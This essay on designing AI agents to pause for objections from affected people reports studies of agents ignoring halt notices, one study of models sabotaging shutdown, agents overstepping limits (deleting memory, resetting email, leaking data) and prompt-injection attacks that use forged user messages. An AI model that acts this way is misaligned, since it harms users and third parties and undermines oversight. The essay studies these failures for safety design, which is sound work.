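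None of the 40 agents stopped. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, essentially the rest of the task. The channel only affected whether they noticed the halt. No agent mentioned it when it appeared in command output, while all 20 agents that saw it in the conversation mentioned it, typically after finishing the work. Munirathinam compares this with an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which several models sabotaged a shutdown in up to 97% of trials to finish their tasks.

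Models don't have to behave this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials even though the notice was in the command output, and it completed the task in all ten trials that had no halt notice.

Munirathinam also tested a halt that does not depend on the model. Ordinary code scanned every tool result for the halt line and ended the run as soon as it found one. On a simulated task with six models, this stopped all 120 runs. When the models decided whether to stop, they did so in 28 of 120 runs, 20 of them with Gemini. The perfect score follows from how the code works, so it shows that the code is reliable but doesn't measure how the models behave.

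These were small experiments with short, read-only tasks on one real server and one simulated system. Most of the models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may respond differently. An agent that runs two more harmless commands and then reports the halt is less worrying than one that keeps deleting files. Agents would probably stop less often for Ben than they did for the server, because he has no operator's authority to cite and doesn't know the special format.

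The code that ended the runs checks the format of the halt line but not who wrote it, so anyone who could place that line on a page the agent reads could stop the agent.

### Agents that obey strangers too readily

Other agents have the opposite fault. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to a chat server and broad control over their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and most of them did not own the agent they were talking to.

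The agents carried out most requests from non-owners that did not look harmful. After a researcher claimed to be in a hurry, an agent called Ash gave him a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. Another agent refused to give out a social security number but revealed it when the researcher asked for the whole email containing it.

In one case, a researcher told the agent Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset its whole email setup, and did so once she agreed. Its owner had to reinstall the software, and the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

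In the case closest to Ben's, Ash had published a post that named six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, objected, fairly, and Ash offered to remove his name. That was a reasonable remedy, but Alex rejected it and kept asking for more. Ash deleted the researchers' names and details from its memory files and showed him what it had removed. It also offered to delete its main memory file, but then withdrew the offer. When Alex told it to leave the server, it agreed and stopped answering other users. Ash's owner then told it that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash agreed to stay.

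Alex was entitled to have his name removed, but not to decide whether other people could use the agent. Ash never distinguished between the two. It also said more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but answered again whenever someone new wrote to it.

The agents were also poor at checking identities. A researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed the trick in the existing chat because the account's permanent ID was still the researcher's, but it accepted the false name in a new private chat. It then deleted its own memory and configuration files on the researcher's instructions.

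In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both agents rightly refused to believe him, but they confirmed their suspicion by asking the chat account he said was stolen. If the story had been true, the real owner would have had no way to convince them.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "stakeholder model", meaning a consistent picture of whom they serve, whom their actions affect and what they owe each of them. Without one, they tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". The researchers were looking for failures and did not measure how often they occur, and these agents had unusually broad permissions. But the cases show that making agents more responsive to strangers would not be enough to protect Ben, because the same agent might let an impostor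 cancel his ticket.

### Why the wording cannot settle who is genuine

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that even a better model couldn't always recognise a genuine objection by reading it carefully. In the paper's example, someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real, but an attacker who invented the approval could use identical wording.

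The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In Ben's example, Ben wrote the email in the first situation and an impostor wrote it in the second. Because nothing the agent can check reveals the difference, the probability p that it pauses after reading the email must be the same in both.

If the agent pauses with probability p, it wrongly ignores the real Ben with probability 1 − p and wrongly obeys the impostor with probability p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pauses 90% of the time ignores Ben in only 10% of cases but obeys the impostor in 90%. A more intelligent model faces the same trade-off because it has no further evidence to reason from.

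The proof applies only when the two situations look identical, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim that this happens in every deployment. Verification can make the situations distinguishable, for example if the agent writes to the address that Ben gave the airline and he confirms the message. The "always" in the title depends on a broader, informal argument that attackers can keep inventing claims an agent can't check.

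Their experiments support that argument. They told an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only to read or summarise messages, then had another model write emails designed to make it send a reply. The attacking model could revise its emails after each failure and succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. The most successful emails also worked on three other models in 63% to 93% of cases.

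Training a model to disregard instructions in emails can also work against people like Ben. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told two versions of Llama to summarise emails and flag anything suspicious. Neither carried out the attacks hidden in the emails, but the ordinary version flagged 89.8% of them, while the version trained to resist prompt injection flagged only 54.6%. A model that behaves the same way might disregard Ben's email without telling Ana.

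### Why a request to stop needs less authority

The proof limits how often an agent can avoid the two errors, but it does not consider how much harm each one causes. If obeying an impostor costs an hour and ignoring Ben costs him his flight, the agent should accept more of the first error to avoid the second. The argument has four premises:

1. A mistaken pause usually costs only time. If an impostor wrote the email, the agent can still change the flight once it finds out.
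2. A mistaken action may be irreversible. If the agent gives up Ben's seat and someone else buys it, he may not get it back.
3. A pause gives the sender little new power. An impostor can't use it to obtain Ana's data or money, or to make the agent do something she never asked for.
4. An agent that can't tell whether a message is genuine should choose the option with the lower expected cost.

A message too weak to justify a new action may therefore still justify a pause. Suppose that pausing to check costs Ana €15 in lost time, whether or not the message is genuine. If it is genuine and the agent ignores it, Ben has to buy another ticket for €300. If the probability that the message is genuine is q, ignoring it has an expected cost of €300 × q, so pausing is cheaper whenever q is above 15/300, or 5%. A short pause can be reasonable even when the message is 95% likely to be fake, though an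 agent should not be allowed to transfer money because of such a message.

Anthropic's constitution partly supports this reasoning. It allows a model to be "less wary" of unverified text purportedly from Anthropic or an operator if following it would make the model more cautious. It also describes stopping as a "null action" that is "rarely going to be harmful", but only when discussing genuine requests from Anthropic, whose ability to stop the model is a safety mechanism. Ben has no such role, so the case for heeding him depends on the argument about the consequences of stopping, and each premise of that argument can fail.

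#### Malicious stopping

The first premise is about a single pause. A person who sends a new objection every ten minutes could keep Ana's agent from ever booking anything, and another agent could easily send thousands. *Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to follow a set of rules that the researcher could secretly edit. Ash then tried to trick other agents into shutting down.

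An agent can limit the damage from repeated stop requests by allowing one unverified pause for each disputed action. To get another pause, the sender would have to prove their identity or supply a new fact. The limit should apply to the action as well as the sender, because an attacker can easily create more email addresses.

An attacker might also disguise a request to act as a request to stop. Someone who writes "stop this trip and cancel both tickets" is asking the agent to do something new. The argument covers only requests like "don't move me," which the agent can follow by leaving the booking alone. A genuine objection can also come with an improper request, such as a demand for Ana's hotel details.

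Models sometimes fail to distinguish authorised requests from unauthorised ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents messages containing one of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the unauthorised request 6% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so in about a third of cases and GPT-5.2 in almost two thirds. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

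#### A rival's objection

Suppose another traveller, Carla, wants the last two seats on the morning flight and asks Ana's agent not to take them. Her interest is real, and she may be honest about who she is. But if the agent pauses, Carla can buy the seats, so the delay gives her what she wants and Ana loses the flight. The first premise therefore fails, and verifying Carla's identity would not help.

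The rules for standing have to exclude this kind of objection, since Carla has no claim to the seats beyond wanting them. The agent can still use information she provides. If she writes that the airline has cancelled the morning flight, the agent can check this without giving her any say over the booking.

#### Tasks where pausing does harm

For some tasks, every minute of delay does more harm. An agent might be closing a security hole while someone is using it to steal data, or reordering medicine for a patient who is about to run out. An anonymous "stop" should not interrupt either task, and in the first case the thief would have an obvious reason to send one.

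Even the flight change can become urgent if the fare will rise by €150 in the next few minutes. A pause then costs Ana €150 instead of €15, so the agent needs a probability of at least 50% to justify it. The agent could reduce that cost by asking the airline to hold the seats while it checks with Ben. A developer can identify many of these cases in advance and specify which actions a stranger may pause and which require stronger evidence before a pause.

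### Why an objection is evidence

An objection may be a warning, though checking it takes time or effort. The off-switch game, a model Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, explains why an agent can also benefit from letting someone stop it.

In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human stop it. Acting has an expected value of E[U], the average of U over the possibilities. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the result is worth the greater of U and 0, and its expected value is E[max(U,0)].

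Deferring is at least as good as either alternative:

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0)

Deferring is never worse on average than acting or switching off, because max(U,0) is never less than U or 0. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. If the robot is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by deferring. Shapira and colleagues similarly conclude that an overconfident system may resist correction.

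Suppose Ana's agent estimates a 70% chance that the early flight is worth €60 to her and a 30% chance that it clashes with an appointment and would cost her €100. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = €12 on average. If the agent asks Ana first, she accepts the good change and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.7 × 60 = €42. Asking is therefore better if the delay costs her less than €30.

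The result depends on who can stop the action. The table shows the average value to Ana if the agent lets different people decide.

| Who can stop the change | When they stop it | Average value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Never | €12 |
| Ana | Whenever it would harm her | €42 |
| Ana, making mistakes | She decides wrongly one time in ten | €34.80 |
| Someone with unrelated interests | Half the time, whatever its value to her | €6 |
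| A rival | Whenever it would help her | −€30 |

In this example, asking Ana gives a better result than acting immediately, unless she is wrong more than about 42% of the time. But asking someone who objects for unrelated reasons gives a worse result than acting without asking, and asking a rival is worse still.

Ben falls between Ana and the person with unrelated interests. Ana wants him at the wedding, so his night shift is a problem for her too, and the agent can learn something from his objection about what she wants. If he objects only because he dislikes early mornings, the agent learns much less.

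These figures count only the value to Ana. If the agent should also give weight to Ben's interests, it has to add his gains and losses to hers. A change that gains Ana €60 is bad overall if it costs Ben €300, but still worthwhile if it costs him €10. Ben would object in both cases, so his objection is good evidence that he expects to lose something but weak evidence of how much. The agent therefore has reason to pause and ask him, but not to give him a veto.

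### A graded response

An agent can respond to an objection in steps, requiring stronger evidence for each more disruptive step. When Ben's email arrives, the software first records it with the time, the sender's address and the action it concerns. Ben doesn't need to prove his identity for this step, because a false entry does little harm. The software should keep the record outside the model's history so that compaction can't remove it.

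The agent then briefly pauses the change to Ben's ticket and anything that depends on it, such as moving the taxi. If it has already given up the old seats, it should secure seats for both passengers before pausing. It can continue to compare hotels. Ash did far more than this when it reset its entire email setup over one message and stopped answering everyone because one person complained.

Next, the agent verifies that Ben sent the message. It should contact him through the address or phone number in the booking, since an impostor would control any contact details in the email. It doesn't need proof of his night shift yet, because being a passenger on the ticket gives him standing. His reasons matter when someone decides the dispute. If the check shows that Ben didn't send the message, the agent can resume.

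If Ben confirms it, the agent tells Ana what he wrote, and she may withdraw the change or keep the early flight for herself alone. If she still wants to move him, the agent should refer the decision about his seat to someone with authority at the company running it or at the airline, because Ana is a party to the dispute. The agent should present both sides and not press for the option that completes its task.

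The agent also tells Ben what it has paused, how long the pause will last and who will decide. It should check the booking with the airline before assuring him that his seat is safe. It should not send him the rest of Ana's plans, because objecting to one change gives him no right to read her mail.

While the dispute is open, the agent must not try to get the same result another way. If it can't change Ben's ticket through the airline, it should not try a travel site or ask another agent to do it. It also should not punish Ben for objecting, as TomWikiAssist did when it accused a Wikipedia editor of harassment. If Ana's agent told the other wedding guests that Ben was ruining her trip, he might not object the next time an agent changed his plans.

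## What the cases share and a design that follows

Banks, Wikipedia's editors and California's traffic officials have all had to decide who may object to an action, how those people find out about it, and what happens until someone settles the dispute. Developers of AI agents have to make the same decisions. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Who can object | How they find out | Time to object | If they stay silent | Immediate effect of an objection | Who decides | Who bears the cost of a mistake |
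|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions (EU) | The person the decision concerns | A message with the result | Depends on the appeal procedure | The decision stands | Usually none | A human reviewer, then a court | The person, until a review succeeds |
| Card payments (US) | The account holder | A monthly statement | 60 days from the statement | The charge stands | The customer can withhold the disputed amount | The bank, then the card network | Usually the shop |
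| Direct debits (Europe) | The account holder | Normally 14 days' notice | Until collection, then eight weeks | The payment goes through | The bank blocks or returns it | The customer | The recipient, who can still claim the debt |
| Wikipedia bots | Almost any editor | Public requests and page histories | No deadline | The edit stays | An editor can undo the edit at once | Other editors and administrators | The operator, and volunteers who clean up |
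| Amazon and Perplexity | The site's owner | Its own investigation | No fixed period | The agent keeps shopping | None from a letter | A court | Both companies, in legal fees |
| Driverless cars (California) | Police, firefighters and the DMV | They see the car or get a report | Often seconds | The car drives on | Staff stop or move the car | The official or the DMV | People on the road, and the company if it loses its permit |
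| Running agents | The user | By watching | Under a minute in a typical turn | The agent continues | Depends on the software | The user | The user and anyone else affected |
| Stop requests from strangers | Anyone who can reach the agent | Often by chance | Until the next tool call | The agent continues | Anything from none to a full shutdown | Usually the model | The stranger or the principal |

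In every row, the action goes ahead if the affected person doesn't object. This is fair to a cardholder who gets a monthly statement and has 60 days to read it, but a shorter deadline can ruin people. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims, and from October 2013 to August 2015 no human took part in its decisions. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), MiDAS automatically issued a finding of fraud if a claimant did not respond within ten days. It then imposed penalties of up to four times the benefits received and began taking money from wages and tax refunds, without a prior hearing. The state agreed to suspend automatic findings while it negotiated over a lawsuit, which settled in 2017.

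As with edits and blocks on Wikipedia, more people can object where a mistaken objection does little harm. Few people in the table hear of an action beforehand, apart from direct debit customers and Wikipedia's editors. Most learn of it from its effects, or only if they are watching when it happens.

Few laws cover the last two rows. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may resume. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he kept, roughly 80% involved no stop. The true share may be lower, because harms stopped early often go unreported.

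People may not stop a machine even when they clearly have the right to. Perez describes a man who got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and later died. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. So a notice about an agent's action should go to a particular person who has a reason to respond, not just to anyone who might see it.

### When a hearing has to come before the loss

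American courts have long had to decide when the government must hear someone before taking something away. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court required a full hearing before a state cut off a person's welfare payments. Six years later, in Mathews v. Eldridge, it considered whether the same rule applied to disability benefits.

George Eldridge was first awarded disability benefits in 1968, according to the opinion published by FindLaw. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire. It then concluded from his answers and from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He could have a hearing afterwards but not before. The Court ruled that this was enough, and based its decision on three factors, which U.S. Reports, the official record of its decisions, lists:

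1. The private interest that the action will affect.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and the probable value of further safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

Unlike welfare, disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so the Court expected a mistaken cut to do less damage. The decisions also rested largely on doctors' reports, which a hearing was unlikely to correct. The encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains that anyone who won at a later hearing received full retroactive payment. But as Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent, the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the payments stopped, and retroactive payments would not have undone those losses.

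The Constitution's due process rules bind the government, not a private company that runs an agent, but the three factors are still a useful guide. Ben could miss the wedding, and no later hearing could change that. The agent is quite likely to make a mistake because it does not know about his night shift, which a single question would reveal. In Eldridge's case, by contrast, the agency already had most of the relevant facts on file. Asking Ben first would make Ana wait an hour, with some risk that the seats will sell out, but the agent should still ask him.

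If the agent instead moves a shared calendar entry from 3:00 to 3:15, little is at stake and anyone can move it back, so it is enough to tell people afterwards.

The wording of the notice affects the second factor. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that explaining a decision to the person concerned reduces errors, because it helps them see where the agency went wrong. A message saying "your booking may change" would not have told Ben that he had a reason to object.

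Critics say that under the test, a hearing matters only for the errors it prevents, although people may also want a say in decisions that affect them. The test also doesn't specify how to weight the factors, so two judges could apply it to the same facts and disagree. An agent's developer needs a more exact rule and a standard way to tell people what is about to happen.

### What to tell the affected person

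A pending-action record is a short message that the company running an agent sends to an affected person before an action takes effect. Suppose Kestrel, a company that manages a block of flats, has an agent reassign 30 parking spaces so that an electrician can install car chargers. On Monday 7 December, Nadia in flat 14 receives this record:

| Field | Nadia's record |
|---|---|
| Identifier | PK-2214 |
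| What will change for you | Your parking space moves from 22 (ground level) to 41 (basement) |
| Responsible organisation | Kestrel, which runs the AI agent that planned this change |
| Authority claimed | Clause 12 of your lease, which lets Kestrel reassign spaces with seven days' notice |
| Takes effect | Monday 14 December, 9 a.m. |
| Reversible until | Friday 18 December, 5 p.m., when the electrician starts work at space 22 |
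| How to object | Reply to this message, phone the office or leave a note there, quoting the identifier. You need not give a reason, but it will help us decide |

The company and its authority need separate fields. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether someone validly granted that permission. Nadia can look up clause 12 in her own lease without trusting the agent.

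"Reversible until" is hard to fill in accurately because even specialists can easily overestimate how reversible an action is. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools that agents use into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read information to R4, which includes sending content to outsiders. Class R1 requires exact restoration, which means that the software has a full record of the earlier state, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 of the others as harder to undo.

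Their next class, R2, allows a small difference from the original state if the principal accepts it. That standard is too weak for people like Nadia, because Kestrel might consider a basement space close enough to her old one. For actions that affect other people, the standard should require acceptance from the person who suffers the difference.

Kestrel should also invite objections only if it can still act on them. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) proposes a certificate for each action that includes whether an approval step can pause it. Some software can hold an action before it takes effect, while other software only receives a report afterwards. Wang tested an implementation on 96 recorded sequences of agent actions and found that ignoring this difference changed how the system handled reviews. The test did not involve affected people.

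#### Keeping the principal's affairs private

A notice can reveal more than the recipient should know. Nadia's record follows Shi and DiFranzo in covering only the action that involves her, so it does not mention who will get space 22 or why other residents are moving. An auditor can use the same identifier to find a fuller record.

Sometimes even a minimal notice reveals too much. Suppose an agent is helping a woman leave a violent partner and has to take her name off their joint phone contract. Notifying the partner could put her in danger. A person at the company should be able to approve the change without notice, and should record the reason so that an auditor can check that the company doesn't use this exception for convenience.

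#### People the agent cannot name

Unlike Kestrel, which has a list of its residents, many agents have no list of the people they affect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) includes among those people anyone who receives an agent's email, sees its posts or owns an account it modifies, and describes notifying all of them as a considerable challenge for companies.

The agent could start with people whose names or accounts appear in the tool call, as Ben's does in the flight change. For others, it can leave a notice where they are likely to look. Kestrel could put up a sign in the garage for visitors and send a copy to the tenants' association, which could object on behalf of people who miss it. If the agent can't reach the people affected, it should prefer an action that is easy to reverse, such as moving five cars for a day before changing all 30 spaces.

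### One objection, from notice to outcome

On Tuesday evening Nadia replies that her van is 2.1 metres high and won't fit in the basement. The software logs her objection and blocks any tool call that involves space 22 or 41. The agent continues with moves that don't depend on either space.

On Wednesday morning the agent uses the phone number in Nadia's tenancy file to check that she sent the message, following the graded response set out for Ben. It also finds in the building plans that the basement has a height limit of 1.9 metres. It proposes giving her space 9, which is on the ground level and currently belongs to Tomás, and moving him to the basement. A member of Kestrel's staff who did not set the agent's task reviews the proposal and approves it, provided Tomás has no valid objection.

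Tomás is now an affected party, so he gets his own record and seven days to object. He drives a small car and doesn't mind. Both moves take effect on Wednesday 16 December, two days before the electrician starts work at space 22. Kestrel sends Nadia the result under the original identifier, with the address of the housing ombudsman in case she still disagrees.

Like Ben, Nadia is entitled to a review but can't veto the change. If she had written only that she liked her old space, the reviewer could have let the change go ahead.

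#### Keeping the promise

Suppose a neighbour who wants the work to start sooner tells the agent to go ahead with Nadia's move after all. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, using a simulated company chat. An agent promised an employee that it would do something, such as book a room. In one version, the employee cancelled the request and a colleague then told the agent to go ahead. Without a written policy, five of the six models tested acted on the colleague's word in 67% to 100% of runs. The sixth, gpt-6.1-sol, did so in 8%.

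Some models also ignored the person who had the right to cancel. Qwen3.5-9B carried out the task in 69% of runs after the employee had directly cancelled it. It often acknowledged the cancellation, then acted anyway a few turns later. Nadia could likewise receive a polite reply on Tuesday and still be given a basement space on Monday.

A written policy on who may cancel was not enough to fix this. With the policy, gpt-6-luna carried out tasks after a valid cancellation in 49% of runs, up from 21% without it. When the agents also kept a list of their promises and whether each was still in force, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% under the policy alone. The study used scripted office conversations and tested promises to do something, not promises to refrain from doing something. Still, its results are a further reason to have ordinary code check each tool call against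 a list of open objections.

#### Undoing one change without undoing others

Now suppose Nadia was travelling and did not see the record until Thursday 17 December. The move has taken effect, but Kestrel can still reverse it until Friday at 5 p.m. Meanwhile, two neighbours have swapped their spaces. If the agent restores last week's parking plan, Nadia will get her space back, but the neighbours' swap will be undone.

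Waghmare and Sufi ran into this problem when testing ways to undo an agent's changes to a file. Going back to a saved copy restored the original text but erased whatever a colleague had written since. Another method compared the file before the agent's change, after it, and after the colleague's edits. It kept the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, and left overlapping edits unresolved. These were small tests on artificial files, but the lesson applies to a parking plan too. Kestrel's agent should reverse only Nadia's move and refer any conflict to a person.

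### When a delay is worth its cost

If every action had to wait for possible objections, agents would be of little use. A developer can use a simple rule to decide when to open an objection window:

p · d · (1 − r) · H > c + f · v

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that the action harms the affected person | 2% |
| d | The chance that notice brings a valid objection when the action would do harm | 50% |
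| r | The share of the harm that a later reversal or payment can recover | 60% |
| H | The size of the harm | $500 or $50 |
| c | The cost of the delay | $0.50 |
| f | The chance of a false objection | 3% |
| v | The cost of reviewing an objection | $20 |

The left side is the lasting harm that a window can be expected to prevent, and the right side is the burden the window imposes. Together they cover the three factors from Mathews. H and r describe what the person could lose, p and d describe the risk of a mistake and the value of asking, and c, f and v describe the burden.

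With a harm of $500, the window prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 500 = $2.00 of lasting harm on average. It costs 0.50 + 0.03 × 20 = $1.10, so the agent should wait. If the harm is only $50, the window prevents just $0.20, so the agent should act and allow a reversal. The two sides are equal at a harm of $275. (A stricter version would also count the cost of reviewing valid objections. That adds $0.20 here and does not change either result.)

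The next table starts from the $500 case and changes one figure at a time.

| Change | Harm prevented | Cost of the window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.00 | $1.10 | Wait |
| Nothing is recoverable | $5.00 | $1.10 | Wait |
| The delay costs $5 | $2.00 | $5.60 | Act |
| Notice brings a valid objection only 10% of the time | $0.40 | $1.10 | Act |
| 30% of notices bring a false objection | $2.00 | $6.50 | Act |

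"Act" still requires telling the affected person promptly, so that they can ask for a reversal while one is still possible. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) proposes a similar standard for an agent that is unsure what its user meant. The agent may look for more information, ask the user, or act and disclose its doubt while the user can still undo the result.

Some actions leave little to recover even if someone notices quickly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an Australian telecommunications company whose bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Halting the bot did not bring back the technicians who had already left. For such actions, r is low and a window is more valuable.

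#### Too many notices

The fourth row of the table creates a bad incentive. If a company sends so many notices that people stop reading them, or writes notices that nobody understands, d falls and the rule no longer requires a window. The value of d should therefore come from tests with clear, occasional notices, not from the company's own results.

The rule also reduces the number of notices, since most small actions don't qualify for a window. A company can report these actions in a weekly summary and save individual messages for changes that might require a quick reply. Kestrel could combine several changes to Nadia's tenancy in one message, as long as she can object to each separately.

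#### Objections as a tactic

False objections raise the cost of a window for everyone. If 30% of notices draw a false objection, waiting is worthwhile only when the harm exceeds $1,625, so a few people who object to everything could take the protection away from those with good reasons. Shops face a similar problem with customers who dispute charges for purchases they received.

Besides limiting each disputed action to one unverified pause, Kestrel could review objections from repeat objectors before pausing anything. It should not charge a fee, which would deter tenants with little money but few determined troublemakers. It should also calculate f without the few people who make most of the false objections, or their objections would still determine whether everyone else gets a window.

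#### Many people and many steps

A single delay can protect a whole group. Suppose the parking changes could cost each of the 30 residents $200. A window for one resident prevents $0.80 of harm and costs $1.10, so it is not worthwhile. A window shared by all 30 prevents $24.00 of harm and costs $18.50, with $0.50 for the delay and $18.00 for reviewing false objections. Kestrel should therefore apply the rule to the whole reassignment rather than to each resident separately.

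Mistakes can also spread from one action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accounts for this in its formula for how many of an agent's actions a company should review. In its example, reviewing an action costs about three times as much as the expected harm from not reviewing it. No review would be worthwhile if errors did not spread, but because they do, the company should review about a fifth of its agent's actions. For Ben, H should therefore include the taxi, the hotel and the message to the bride's family, and the window should open before the flight change that sets off the rest.

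#### Who chooses the figures

The company running the agent will usually estimate these figures, and it benefits from a low result. Regulators could set minimum values for common actions, such as cancelling a booking or changing someone's account. The estimate of harm should also reflect the affected person's circumstances. One person might lose $500 by missing a shift while another loses their job, much as the Eldridges lost more than the amount of their missed payments.

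### Holding an action while the agent works

Agents act much faster than people can respond. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026) cites records from coding agents in which the median tool call took 1.1 seconds, while people typically take tens of minutes to answer an email. An agent that stopped all work during every objection window would lose most of its speed.

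An agent doesn't have to stop while it waits for an answer. In the system described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), software saves the complete tool call, asks someone to approve it and lets the agent do other tasks until the answer arrives. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can look for missing information itself or ask a busy human. If asking is only a small burden, the agent does best to ask immediately and keep searching in the meantime. Ana's agent could write to Ben as soon as it chooses the early flight, and compare hotels while it waits for his reply. This reduces c, because only part of the task is on hold.

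Much of the necessary software already exists. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found 15 commercial systems that can pause an agent to get a person's approval. Those systems usually ask the user, so a developer would have to add a way to reach other people the action affects.

The seller can also create the window for objections. Under the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), a proposal for stablecoin purchases, the seller reserves the goods, appointment or airline seat before the buyer's agent commits to paying. If the buyer doesn't authorise the payment in time, the reservation lapses. Ben could object during that period, and neither side would have to reverse a payment.

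*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, proposes clearance periods for deals between agents of different organisations. Each principal would have time to intervene after the agents agree but before the transaction clears. The report also suggests mandatory delays in markets where many agents react to the same signal, since thousands of agents switching suppliers at once could cause prices to swing. Both measures give principals or regulators time to respond, so a market operator would have to extend them to give other affected people that time too.

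#### What silence should mean

The designs differ on what happens if nobody answers. The hold in *Right to History* (2026) treats a missed deadline as a refusal. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) instead has the bank pass the case to someone more senior while the payment stays on hold. MiDAS treated silence as grounds for a finding of fraud.

Treating silence as refusal would be too strict for Nadia's parking space, since any resident who ignored their mail could block the work. Kestrel can reasonably go ahead if its message reached her, she had a week to reply, and it can still reverse the move. If the message bounced, Kestrel should try her phone or put a letter through her door. If the loss would be large and permanent, silence should never count as consent, and a person should decide.

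#### When reviewers cannot keep up

A way to object is useless if nobody answers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) discusses Holmes v. Knodell, a lawsuit over access to SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Applicants waited a long time on the phone and often couldn't reach anyone. The failure came from how the whole system worked, not from a single rule or faulty decision.

Kestrel's reviewers could fall behind in the same way. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum workload for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more people. They also suggest slipping known mistakes into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. They do not test any of these measures, but a fixed limit would at least stop a company from running more agents than its staff can supervise.

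Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, add that an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, so a reviewer who sees only the last step may approve it. Their paper is theoretical, but Ben's case shows how this could happen. Someone asked only to approve a new taxi time would not know that Ben can't be on the flight before it.

Software can reduce the workload by holding only actions that are hard to undo. Before executing a tool call, *CoAgent* (2026) saves whatever it needs to reverse the call. It holds irreversible actions, such as payments and emails, until the agents ahead in the queue have finished. Waghmare and Sufi's software asks for approval of any call in classes R2 to R4. They applied it to 2,158 recorded agent runs, including some in which an attacker had manipulated the agent. It would have held the harmful action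 in all 29 attacks where they could identify one, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or changes data.

But it would also have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, or about three times for every two runs. The simpler rule would have asked almost as often. Because this was a replay, nobody had to answer those requests, so the results don't show how carefully people would have read them.

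#### Approvals that go out of date

The longer an action waits, the more likely it is that something changes. Suppose Kestrel's reviewer approves space 9 for Nadia on Wednesday, and on Friday a surveyor finds that a pipe above it has lowered the clearance to 2 metres. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* would resume the saved call exactly as the reviewer approved it, which would now be a mistake.

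*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording the facts behind each approval. The approval lapses if any of those facts change, so the software must check them again just before it acts. In one example, an insurance agent may approve payouts below $5,000 on its own. It approves $4,800, but a new estimate raises the claim to $7,200. The system withholds the payment until a senior colleague has reviewed it.

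The researchers tested this on 42 scripted cases they wrote themselves. In 15 of them, an approval became invalid before the action was complete. The system held 14 of these actions in time and arranged compensation for the other. A comparison system missed all 15, but it was easy to beat because the researchers had designed it never to recheck its approvals. Rechecking also created more work for humans, who had to decide on 14 of the 43 proposed actions, compared with five without rechecking.

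The software can recheck only facts that someone has recorded. If the surveyor emails a colleague about the pipe and nobody enters the new clearance, Nadia's approval will still look valid on Wednesday morning. She should therefore be able to object through her record until the move takes effect, even after accepting the new space.
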